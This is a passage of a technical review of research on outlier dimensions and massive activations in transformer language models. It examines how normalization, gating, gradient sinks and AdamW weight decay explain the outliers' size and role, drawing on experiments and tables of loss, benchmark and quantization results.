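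The outlier is still large after the division, at about 23 in the first case and 30 in the second. The learned gain then removes most of it. In a baseline model that Qiu and colleagues examined, most gains are close to 1, but the gain on the outlier dimension, 304, falls as low as 0.004. The model's width is 2,048, so no normalized entry can exceed about 45, and a gain of 0.004 reduces even that to 0.18. The next block therefore receives shrunken ordinary features and almost none of the outlier that shrank them.

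Qiu and colleagues prove a bound that describes this. Let $r = |h_k|/\lVert h\rVert$ be the outlier's size relative to the length of the whole vector, let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gain, and suppose the gain on the outlier dimension is at most $\epsilon\, g_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

In the example, $r^2$ is about 0.5 when the outlier is 32 and 0.9 when it is 96. With ordinary gains of 1 and a tiny $\epsilon$, the corresponding bounds are 0.71 and 0.32, which match the values of the ordinary entries. When the ordinary gains differ, the output can be smaller than the bound, but most of the baseline's gains are close enough to 1 for the bound to be a reasonable estimate.

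The bound shows only that a network could control scale this way. We would also expect a tiny gain if the outlier were an accident, because suppressing it would help the next block work better. To control scale with the outlier, the network would have to make it larger at tokens where the ordinary features should be weaker. Qiu and colleagues show that the outlier dimensions are large across tokens and inputs, but they do not report whether their size varies this way.

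Even a constant outlier could be useful, however, because it preserves some information about the strength of the ordinary features that RMSNorm would otherwise erase. Suppose the outlier stays at 96 while the ordinary entries double from 1 to 2. After RMSNorm, the ordinary entries rise from 0.32 to 0.55. Without the outlier, they would be 1 both times.

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, proposed much the same explanation for an image generator. StyleGAN's pictures often contained a blob that looked like a water droplet, and even when the blob wasn't visible, the network's internal maps had a strong spike in one spot. The network normalized each map separately, which removed differences in strength between maps. Karras and colleagues hypothesized that the spike dominated the normalization statistics and so let the generator set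 the strength of the signal everywhere else.

Removing the normalization made the spikes disappear. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the droplet failed to form and the picture was badly corrupted, so the trained generator depended on it. But StyleGAN's outliers were evidently not necessary, because a redesigned generator that adjusted its weights instead of normalizing its activations had no droplets and produced images of about the same quality. It scored 4.39 on a standard error measure for generated faces, compared with 4.40 for the original.

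Some language models also use normalization to control scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B that write mainly in directions with little direct effect on the output layer's scores. These neurons lengthen the hidden vector, so the final normalization shrinks everything else in it. This makes the model less confident but barely changes its ranking of the candidate words. For example, if the only two candidates have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98 percent, and halving both scores lowers that to 88 percent.

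That supports the general mechanism, though these neurons are not themselves outlier dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models and gives a different explanation for them. Together with the output matrix, they raise the scores of frequent words, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. On this account, they contribute directly to the prediction rather than setting the scale of other features. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so both explanations could be right about different dimensions.

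### Capping the outliers during training

To test whether rescaling helps, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and capped every activation in the residual stream at a fixed value throughout training. Some of the models also used gated attention, which reduces sinks and massive activations and, they say, leaves mainly the outlier dimensions.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
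|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard | Cap at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard | Cap at 100 | – | Diverged |
| Standard | Cap at 10 | – | Diverged |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Cap at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | Cap at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

Divergence means the loss stops falling and training fails. With standard attention, even the cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes. The gated model trained successfully under a cap of 10, with a loss only 0.003 higher. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting the rescaling in attention is the main source of instability, and that outlier dimensions make a smaller contribution of their own.

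The divergence is weak evidence that a model needs activations above 100. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed where normalization takes place and trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was 92, and its perplexity was no worse. The capped models instead kept a design that tends to produce huge values, and the cap cut those values off. A hard cap also blocks the gradient through every entry that exceeds it, which can disturb training whether or not the large values are useful.

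For outlier dimensions, the more relevant result comes from the gated model with a cap of 10, whose extra loss of 0.003 raises perplexity by about 0.3 percent. Qiu and colleagues report one loss for each design and no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. In later, larger experiments, the same laboratory treated differences of up to 0.0007 as close to the noise level, so the gap of 0.003 is probably real but small.

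The experiment may also understate what outliers do, because it capped their absolute size, and rescaling depends on their size relative to the other entries. In a vector of 2,048 entries, one entry of 10 shrinks the others by about 2 percent if they are of size 1, but by a third if they are of size 0.2. A network under a cap of 10 could therefore keep much of the rescaling by making its ordinary features smaller or by using several moderately large dimensions. The experiment did not measure the ratio between outliers and ordinary features in the capped models, so it's unclear how much rescaling the cap prevented.

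Qiu and colleagues also limited the outliers indirectly by replacing the SiLU function in SwiGLU with a sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1. With the sigmoid, the largest activation at the end of training was 1,300 instead of 6,000, and the loss was 0.011 higher. They argue that SwiGLU usually performs better than the sigmoid version because it more easily produces the outliers needed for rescaling.

With gated attention, the sigmoid version did slightly better than SwiGLU (1.955 compared with 1.957). Qiu and colleagues cite this reversal as evidence for the gate they later add to RMSNorm, but the sigmoid version was already ahead without that gate. If smaller outliers explain the sigmoid's original disadvantage, the outliers that mattered were probably those connected with attention, not the outlier dimensions.

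### Removing the normalization

If outliers work through normalization, a network without it should have no reason to form them. Qiu and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh,

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

in which one large entry has no effect on the others. The largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216. The paper gives the cost as 0.259, which is the gap to the baseline with gated attention. Compared with the standard baseline in the table, the cost is 0.252.

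This is by far the largest effect in the study and the hardest to interpret. The Dynamic Tanh model diverged at a learning rate of 0.001, so Qiu and colleagues trained it at 0.0005, about a ninth of the baseline's rate. A model that takes much smaller steps may learn less from the same amount of text. Removing normalization also removes its other benefits for training, so the extra loss does not measure the value of outliers alone. Other groups, including Sun, Canziani and colleagues, found that the same replacement barely hurt performance.

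Adding gates recovered most of the lost performance. With gated attention, the Dynamic Tanh model could use a learning rate of 0.002 and reached 2.041. With a second gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer, it reached 1.969, only 0.005 above the standard baseline, and its largest activation was 53. A model with neither RMSNorm nor large outliers can therefore come close to an ordinary one. But the comparable RMSNorm model with both gates did better, at 1.951, so the gates did not fully replace normalization.

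Removing normalization from a finished model does much less harm. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, a method similar to RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean. They replaced each token's own divisor with a fixed number, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model between steps. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with a loss of 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalization intact. The gap in the smaller models ranged from 0.014 to 0.067, and longer fine-tuning did not close it.

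When the divisor is fixed, outliers can't rescale the other features, because no entry can change the divisor. The confidence neurons stopped working for the same reason. Baroni and colleagues also penalized differences between tokens in the spread of their final vectors, which discouraged the unusually large vectors that GPT-2 forms at the first token. The models still predicted nearly as well, which is good evidence that a trained GPT-2 doesn't need to control scale this way once its weights have adjusted.

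The result is weaker evidence on whether scale control is useful. With a fixed divisor, a block can weaken a signal by writing smaller numbers, so the fine-tuned models had a simpler replacement for the method they lost. They also lost a safeguard against overconfidence. On an unfiltered collection of text, the largest model's median loss was close to that of the original GPT-2, but its average loss jumped to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. All the models had already trained with normalization, so the experiment cannot rule out that rescaling matters during training, as Qiu and colleagues argue.

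### Moving the outlier into the parameters

Another way to test the rescaling account is to keep the mechanism and move the large number somewhere else. Qiu and colleagues did this with PreAffine, which multiplies the vector by a learned list of numbers $p$ before normalization:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(h) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(p \odot h).$$

Outliers appear in the same dimensions at nearly every token, so a fixed multiplier on those dimensions can replace the large activations. If PreAffine's multiplier $p$ is 7.19 in one dimension and 1 elsewhere, an activation of 13.4 in that dimension changes the normalization denominator as much as an activation of 96 would without PreAffine.

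In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In a model with about 24 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single dimension was persistently large. The larger model's outliers grew rapidly at the start of training but faded after about the first tenth. $p$ was probably too small to replace the outliers at first, then replaced them as it grew.

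The learned values partly fit this explanation. The multiplier of 7.19 belongs to dimension 1326 of the larger model, where the gain after normalization was only 0.06. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that the dimension affects the denominator while its direct contribution is suppressed. But the activation is multiplied by both values, whose product is 0.43. If they belong to the same layer, the next block receives the original activation at 0.43 times the weight of an ordinary activation, compared with as little as 0.004 in the baseline. The dimension in PreAffine may therefore carry information as well as set the scale.

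PreAffine shows that the residual stream itself doesn't need such large values. It cannot show that rescaling is useful, because the model can still rescale the same way, with the large value now inside the normalization step.

### Replacing the outlier with a gate

GatedNorm gives the model a direct way to shrink its features. It first computes $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$ and then multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1:

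$$y' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y.$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ reduces the vector to a few numbers, for example 16, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ expands them into one multiplier per dimension. This adds 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, about 0.2 percent (the paper reports 2 percent), and makes it about 5 percent slower. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total parameter count the same.

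Adding GatedNorm to gated attention lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. GatedNorm also lowered the loss by 0.004 in a model with linear attention, which has no softmax. That model had no massive activations but still had outlier dimensions, and its largest activation fell from 510 to 110. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the network no longer scaled any dimension down sharply after normalization.

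These results fit the idea that outliers disappear when something else rescales the other features. But an outlier shrinks all the ordinary entries by the same factor, while GatedNorm's gate applies a separate factor to each. GatedNorm could therefore lower the loss by filtering out individual features rather than by replacing an outlier.

Qiu and colleagues helped separate these effects by testing a version in which the gate produced a single multiplier for the whole vector, which is much closer to what an outlier does. This version reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the full gate, but the model performed about the same as the baseline. This is some of the best evidence for the rescaling account, because a close substitute for the outliers reduced them without hurting the model. The result also suggests that most of GatedNorm's improvement comes from the full gate's finer control,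 so it should not count as a measure of how much harm outliers do.

The form of the gate also mattered, and an unstable gate can apparently be worse than an outlier. Without the sigmoid's limits of 0 and 1, the outliers were erratic during training, and versions with a single multiplier diverged.

Results with GatedNorm also suggest that models use outliers mainly to set the scale of the other features, rather than to preserve information about how strong those features were. The gate reads the vector after RMSNorm has removed its length, so it can choose a scale based on the vector's direction but cannot recover the strength of the ordinary features unless an outlier has preserved it. GatedNorm would therefore be a poor substitute for outliers whose main purpose was to preserve that information, yet the outliers shrink with it. They still peak at 430, which is large enough for some of them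 to be serving that purpose. *SeeDNorm* (2025) proposes a normalization better suited to preserving length. It adjusts the gain using a number computed from the vector before normalization, and limits that number with a tanh function so that outliers do not dominate it.

Qiu and colleagues capped the outliers in models with gated attention, but not in models that also had GatedNorm. Repeating the test in those models would help show whether GatedNorm sets the scale of the other features in place of the outliers. If it does, capping the outliers at 10 should no longer hurt performance.

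### Larger models and 4-bit arithmetic

The differences in loss in the small models are only a few thousandths, so Qiu and colleagues tested PreAffine and GatedNorm in two larger mixture-of-experts models, one with about 7 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and one with about 24 billion trained on 500 billion tokens. All versions used gated attention. The scores in the table are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. For the 4-bit scores, they first applied SmoothQuant, which makes activations easier to round by moving some of their scale into the weights.

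| Model | Addition | Average score, 16 bits | Average score, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 41.73 | Not reported |
| 7B | PreAffine | 42.85 | Not reported |
| 7B | GatedNorm | 43.11 | Not reported |
| 24B | None | 52.71 | 51.23 |
| 24B | PreAffine | 52.99 | 50.23 |
| 24B | GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.56 |

GatedNorm raised the average score by 1.4 points in the smaller model and 2.1 in the larger. Much of the larger model's gain came from MATH, a set of competition problems, where its score rose from 53.92 to 62.70. Without MATH, its average gain would be 1.4 points. These scores show that a model can lose most of its outlier dimensions and improve, but they don't show that losing the outliers caused the improvement, because the gate can do more than rescale.

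When quantized from 16 bits to 4, the model with GatedNorm lost 1.2 points on average, and the model with no addition lost 1.5. The difference was larger on MGSM, a set of multilingual school math problems, where the model with GatedNorm lost 3.7 points and the other lost 6.7. Most of GatedNorm's lead at 4 bits was already present at 16 bits, so comparing only the 4-bit averages overstates how much GatedNorm helps with quantization.

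PreAffine halved the largest activation in the residual stream, but the model lost 2.8 points when quantized to 4 bits, nearly twice as much as the unmodified model. The matrices inside each block take the normalized vector as input, so a smaller peak in the residual stream does not guarantee that their inputs are easier to round. Qiu and colleagues explain that PreAffine moves the outliers, while GatedNorm reduces the need for them.

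### Why would training need rescaling?

Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for training, but say in their limitations section that they did not investigate why. In a conference talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu again calls rescaling crucial for stable optimization, but the abstract does not explain why. Without an explanation, it is difficult to predict when a model should need outliers or how large they should be.

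*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, suggests that the answer involves the learning rate. Qiu and others trained a 28-layer model at three times its best learning rate, with and without GatedNorm, changing nothing else. They counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than 0.1 above its recent median. GatedNorm reduced spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps.

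Without the gate, the outliers grew almost in proportion to the learning rate. With the gate, the outliers at three times the best rate were smaller than the ungated model's at the normal rate. The Qwen Team infers that training at high learning rates requires rescaling, and that a network without a gate rescales by growing outliers, which leave it fragile. This would explain why GatedNorm has little effect on the final loss under normal conditions. In the same report, it lowered the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model only from 1.789 to 1.787.

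The laboratory built the gate into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that trained without a single loss spike. The model also had a new optimizer and a wider residual stream, so its smooth training is weak evidence about the gate alone. The controlled comparison is better evidence that GatedNorm stabilizes training, but it doesn't establish that outliers do, because larger steps might produce larger activations even if the network has no use for them. In that comparison, the model without the gate had plenty of outliers and its loss still spiked ten times as often, so if outliers do stabilize training, they are much less effective than the gate.

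The size of the outliers also doesn't reliably indicate how stable training will be. At twice the best learning rate, models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, had larger peak activations than a model trained with the more common AdamW, but they spiked less often (0.2 times per 10,000 steps, compared with 4.3). A more direct test of whether outliers provide rescaling that training needs would be to cap them at a high learning rate, with and without GatedNorm. If they do, the cap should cause many more spikes in the model without GatedNorm and make little difference in the model with it.

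## Do massive activations keep training stable?

Once two entries dominate the first token's vector, making them ten times larger barely changes what later blocks receive, because RMSNorm divides out the extra size. So neither the bias account nor the no-op account explains why massive activations reach the thousands. Their size does matter during training, when backpropagation works back through the layers from the loss to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal value would change the loss. RMSNorm makes these gradients smaller when its input is large. Chen, Lin and Yao argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that massive activations grow because they limit the first token's gradients.

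### How gradients collect at the first token

Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a head's output at token $t$, which is $\sum_j a_{tj}v_j$. A change in the first token's value vector $v_1$ affects the output at every token that attends to it, in proportion to the attention weight, so

$$\nabla_{v_1} L = \sum_{t} a_{t1}\,\delta_t.$$

If the first token is an attention sink, the weights $a_{t1}$ are large for nearly every position $t$, and the sum includes gradients from the whole text. Chen, Lin and Yao call the result a gradient sink.

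Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the first token an attention weight of 0.5, and their gradients all have the same length. The weighted sum of these gradients is 500 times as long as one of them if they all point in the same direction, but only about 16 times as long ($\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5^2}$) if they are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. Chen, Lin and Yao prove more generally that if the gradients share an average component $\mu$ and the first token receives a total attention of $M$, the expected squared length of its value gradient is at least $M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

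Keys collect gradients in a similar way, but the gradient spike at the first token is several times larger for values than for keys. The first token's query receives no gradient, because that token can attend only to itself, whatever its query is.

The researchers measured these gradients in several existing language models and in models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. The first token's gradient at the attention block's normalized input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

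### How a large activation shrinks the gradient

To reach earlier layers through the attention block, this gradient has to pass back through RMSNorm. If $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ and the largest gain is $g_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert \le \frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y L\rVert.$$

RMSNorm divides $x$ by its root-mean-square, so a small change in a large $x$ produces an even smaller change in the output $y$, and therefore a small change in the loss.

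In the LLaMA2-7B example from earlier, the first token has a root-mean-square of about 46, compared with 0.2 for a token whose entries are all 0.2. If all the gains are 1, a gradient of length 100 at the first token comes out with a length of at most 2.2, while a gradient of length 1 at the ordinary token can come out with a length of 5, so the hundredfold excess is gone. Making the massive activations ten times larger would barely change the forward pass, but it would lower the limit at the first token to 0.22. Their raw size may therefore be useful for limiting the gradient there.

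The damping could matter because changes to a gradient compound from layer to layer. If every layer of a 32-layer model increased the first token's gradient by 10 percent, it would be 21 times as large when it reached the bottom. Chen, Lin and Yao compared the gradient on either side of each attention block and found that its length hardly changed, except in some cases in the first layer. Inside the block, attention greatly amplified the first token's gradient, and RMSNorm then reduced it almost exactly in inverse proportion to the size of the activations.

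That inverse proportion follows from the definition of RMSNorm, so observing it confirms the arithmetic but does little to explain why the activations are large. The loss doesn't reward small gradients. RMSNorm also removes any part of the gradient that would directly lengthen or shorten $x$, since its output doesn't depend on the length of $x$, so the vector must grow by some other route. Chen, Lin and Yao show how a large activation would help once a gradient sink exists, but they don't trace how training arrives at one.

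### Giving the model another way to reduce the gradient

If massive activations grow in response to the gradient sink, they should shrink when something else weakens it. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its own length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v.$$

Each head learns its own $C$, which starts at the squared length of a typical value vector in an untrained model. V-scale leaves vectors much longer than this typical length nearly unchanged and shrinks much shorter ones. Sink tokens usually have very short value vectors, so V-scale mainly affects them. For example, if the first token's value vector is a tenth of the typical starting length, V-scale multiplies the gradient by about 0.03 along the vector and by about 0.01 perpendicular to it. V-scale doesn't alter the queries or keys, so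 it doesn't change how the attention weights are calculated.

The researchers trained an ordinary model and a V-scale model at each of the three sizes, on 10 to 26 billion tokens. V-scale reduced the median ratio of the first token's gradient to the early-token average from 40.3 to 5.6. The share of heads with a sink stayed about the same, though it rose slightly in several layers. The first token's vector became clearly shorter, as did the feed-forward outputs that create massive activations.

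The paper plots these reductions without stating the peak values, but a compression test on the largest models gives some idea of their effect. The test used 8-bit arithmetic with one fixed step size for all the tokens entering a layer, a method that is very sensitive to outliers, and the V-scale model lost much less accuracy.

| Test of the 1-billion-parameter models | Ordinary | V-scale |
|---|---|---|
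| WikiText perplexity | 22.84 | 22.83 |
| WikiText perplexity, 8 bits with a fixed step | 33.55 | 25.46 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 15.27 | 15.91 |
| Average accuracy on ten tasks | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Finding one fact in 2,048 tokens | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| Finding one fact in 8,192 tokens | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Finding one of several facts in 2,048 tokens | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| Finding one of several facts in 8,192 tokens | 48.3% | 62.0% |

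The single-fact rows come from the harder of two such tests. On the easier one, both models scored about 98 percent at 2,048 tokens, but at 8,192 tokens V-scale scored 99.0 percent and the other model 94.2 percent. For the longer texts, the researchers used a method that extends the range of positions a trained model can handle.

Losing much of the massive activation evidently did not harm prediction, but it is less clear whether it helped. Most of the gain in average accuracy comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which both models scored close to 50 percent. The gains in finding one of several facts are larger and appear at every length tested, but the reported margins of error come from repeating the test on the same two models, so they don't measure how much retrieval would vary between training runs.

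The sinks survived, which is the more informative result. If massive activations existed to create sinks, shrinking the activations should have weakened the sinks. On the gradient account, sinks concentrate the gradient, and massive activations grow in response.

V-scale also changes the forward pass, so it could shrink massive activations for reasons unrelated to gradients. A value vector that is already a tenth of the usual length becomes about a hundred times shorter still, which makes it very easy for a head to do nothing. If massive activations mainly help a head by making the first token's value tiny, they should shrink under V-scale even if gradients are irrelevant. Separating the two explanations requires reducing the gradient without changing the forward values. Chen, Lin and Yao ran this backward-only control at 0.3 billion parameters but not at 1 billion. All the results in the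 table come from the larger model, where V-scale could be working through either mechanism.

### Is there a model with sinks and no damping?

V-scale replaces one way of damping the gradient with another, so it can't show that training needs damping. Testing this would require a model with strong attention sinks and nothing to damp the gradients that collect at them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model that kept its attention sinks with a peak activation of only 92. Its attention values were computed from the residual stream without normalization, so a massive activation could not have damped the gradient that returns through them. If massive activations help mainly by damping this gradient, they would have had little benefit in this model, which fits the low peak. The model still predicted as well as the standard one, so training evidently worked without that damping. However,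 the researchers did not measure gradients, and the model's extra normalization of each block's output may have limited them.

Their models trained only on long contexts are harder to reconcile with the account. Losing most of their sinks should have relieved the gradient pressure, yet in three of the four models the peak was roughly ten times its usual size. Even if sinks survived at positions the measurement missed, the account doesn't obviously explain why the peak grew so much.

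Standard training methods also limit the harm from large gradients. Both groups used gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 1.0. They also used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a gradient that is always a hundred times too large doesn't produce steps a hundred times too large. A large gradient from the first token could still distort the steps, because a weight's gradient is a sum over all tokens and the first token could count for as much as a hundred others. This distortion is a subtler problem than instability, and final loss might not reveal it. The divergence of Qiu and colleagues' capped models doesn't establish that massive activations keep training stable either, because the cap itself blocks gradients.

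### Growth as a by-product of optimization

Other researchers start from the growth of massive activations during training and ask what sets their size. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and come with publicly released copies from throughout training. For each layer, they divided the largest activation by the median and fitted the ratio at training step $t$ with

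$$r(t) = K + A\,e^{-\kappa(\tau t + t_0)}\,\log(\tau t + t_0).$$

The logarithm makes the curve rise, and the exponential can later pull it down. In the middle layers, the ratio usually kept rising slowly until training ended, while in the first few and last few layers it peaked early and then fell. On average, the formula accounted for 98.4 percent of the variation across 188 layers.

The fit shows that growth is regular but doesn't explain why. The researchers chose the formula after looking at the curves, fitted its five parameters separately for each layer, and left the theoretical reason for the shape open. The ratio can also rise while the outlier shrinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that in one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400, although the outlier peaked around step 20,000 and then shrank. The ratio kept rising because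 the median fell faster.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, who wrote that later paper, propose a mechanism. Let $w$ be the weights that write to an outlier's dimension. AdamW updates them by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The gradient term pushes the weights outward, weight decay pulls them inward in proportion to their size, and growth stops when the two balance. If the outward push weakens as $c/m$, where $m$ is the size of the outlier and $c$ is a constant, the balance is

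$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}.$$

Cutting weight decay to a quarter should therefore double the peak. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4 in the 51-million-parameter model and found that the peak scaled as $\lambda$ to the power of −0.51 to −0.57, close to the predicted −0.5. However, they chose the $c/m$ form to match this result, so the agreement is not an independent test of the prediction. Stronger weight decay also made the peak come earlier.

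In a more direct test, they took a copy of the model from near the peak and trained it for 8,000 more steps, with and without weight decay. At a constant learning rate, the median activation fell by 11 percent with weight decay and kept rising without it. The massive activation was noisier and leveled off instead of falling.

AdamW's rescaling helps explain how an outlier can become huge even if it barely lowers the loss. AdamW divides a parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce a substantial step. In Pythia-410m, the raw outward push on the large dimensions was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01, so without rescaling, weight decay would have kept them from growing. After rescaling, the push on the large dimensions exceeded weight decay, while the push on randomly chosen dimensions stayed near zero.

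Chance also determines which dimensions become outliers. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no dimension in common among their top three. In the version the researchers tracked most closely, the outlier dimensions were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the first token's squared length rose from 55 percent at step 16,000 to 99 percent at the end of training, largely because the values in the other dimensions shrank.

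Massive activations may still have a useful function, and one experiment suggests that training maintains the size of the first token's activations. When the researchers deleted the weights that write to the largest outlier in the 51-million-parameter model and resumed training, the outlier grew back within a few hundred steps. When they doubled the outlier instead, training reduced it. Both happened regardless of weight decay. They also enlarged the first token's activations by the same total amount through either one dimension or sixteen. Training removed 73 percent of the excess with one dimension and 71 percent with sixteen, so it seems to regulate the activations' overall size rather than any particular dimension.

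The gradient account explains why training would enlarge a first token that is too small, since such a token would let more of the gradient through, but not why training would shrink one that is too large. The regrowth is also weak evidence for gradient control in particular, because an outlier that supplied a bias or a no-op would presumably grow back too.

The paper's test of the damping itself is less convincing. The researchers deleted the large dimensions one at a time and multiplied the first token's gradient by the token's root-mean-square. The product should stay constant if the gradient is inversely proportional to the root-mean-square. It was 0.94 after they deleted the largest outlier and between 0.89 and 0.95 after the other deletions. But deleting the largest outlier changed the root-mean-square by only about 5 percent. If these products are relative to the intact model, as seems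 likely, an unchanged gradient would have given about 0.95. A larger change in the root-mean-square would test this relationship much better.

### Does weight decay cause the growth or limit it?

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon and colleagues find that AdamW's updates drive the growth of massive activations, while weight decay limits it and eventually reverses it. Removing weight decay should therefore produce a larger peak, and when Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed it at 7 billion parameters, the peak rose from 3,818 to 12,275. The McClendon paper's subtitle seems to contradict this result because it refers to "weight-decay-driven growth", but the conflict is only in the wording.

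Under the square-root rule, cutting weight decay about tenfold should make the peak 3.2 times as high. With no weight decay, the rule sets no limit, so 12,275 may just be the value the activation had reached when training stopped.

The same experiments varied several other training settings. The baseline trained on 100 billion tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. AdamW's $\beta_2$, which controls how slowly its running estimate of typical gradient sizes changes, was 0.95.

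| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate held constant | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
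| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The size of the outliers is almost unrelated to how well a model predicts. The best model in the table has a peak of 1,848, the worst has a peak of 1,447, and the model with the largest peak is slightly worse than the baseline. The lower peak after 200 billion tokens is consistent with outliers rising and then declining, although McClendon and colleagues established that pattern in much smaller models.

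Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the share of attention heads with a sink is a better sign of healthy training, because it fell when the learning rate, weight decay or $\beta_2$ was badly chosen. The constant learning rate is an exception, since it gave the second-highest share in the table but a perplexity of 10.7.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether massive activations grow with the learning rate. One might expect them to if their role were to stabilize training, because training is most fragile at high learning rates. In one experiment, the peak activation fell from 3,773 to 2,723 when the learning rate doubled from 0.0006 to 0.0012. In the Qwen Team's models, however, outliers grew almost in proportion to the learning rate. The two groups used different architectures and settings, so the relationship may depend on details that neither experiment isolated.

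### Why later layers leave the outliers alone

A later block could cancel a massive activation at any point by writing an equally large value of the opposite sign, yet most blocks don't. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, attribute this to what they call read-blindness: blocks write to the outlier's dimension but largely ignore it when they read the stream. To measure this, they compare the squared weights that a matrix gives to one dimension, $s_k$, with the average over all dimensions, $\bar s$:

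$$\text{blindness} = \frac{1}{1 + s_k/\bar s}.$$

An average dimension scores 0.5, and one that the matrix ignores completely scores 1. In a model with 1.28 billion parameters, the dimensions with massive activations typically scored 0.75 for the value matrix and 0.63 for the feed-forward input matrices, in the layers where these scores were highest. The same dimensions scored about 0.5 for the matrices that write to the residual stream.

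"Blindness" is too strong a word for these scores. A score of 0.75 means that the squared weights on a dimension are a third of the average, so the matrix still reads that dimension at more than half the usual strength. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, where normalization leaves the other entries near zero, the outliers would still dominate what the block reads. The scores fit better with blocks weakening a very large input than with blocks being unable to detect it.

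The most relevant result comes from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who calculated how the next AdamW step would change a trained model's massive activations. The step would enlarge them in every layer. Most of the increase would come from AdamW's running averages of past gradients and much less from the new gradient, while weight decay would shrink the activations. This matches the balance that McClendon and colleagues describe, although it covers a single step at one point in training.

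The researchers also found that changing the weights that read the outlier dimensions would raise the loss more than changing the weights that write to them. The writing weights can therefore drift without raising the loss much. They suspect that massive activations are an unintended consequence of storing features that don't depend on the token. But drift accounts for only part of the growth, because the gradient of the loss also pushed the weights that write the strongest outliers in deep layers to grow.

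They then trained versions of the model in which certain matrices could not become read-blind. Forcing the value matrix to treat all directions equally barely reduced the peak, from 2,270 to 2,120, and hardly changed perplexity, which went from 14.21 to 14.24. Fixing the feed-forward input matrices at their random starting values reduced the peak far more, to 681, and improved perplexity to 13.67.

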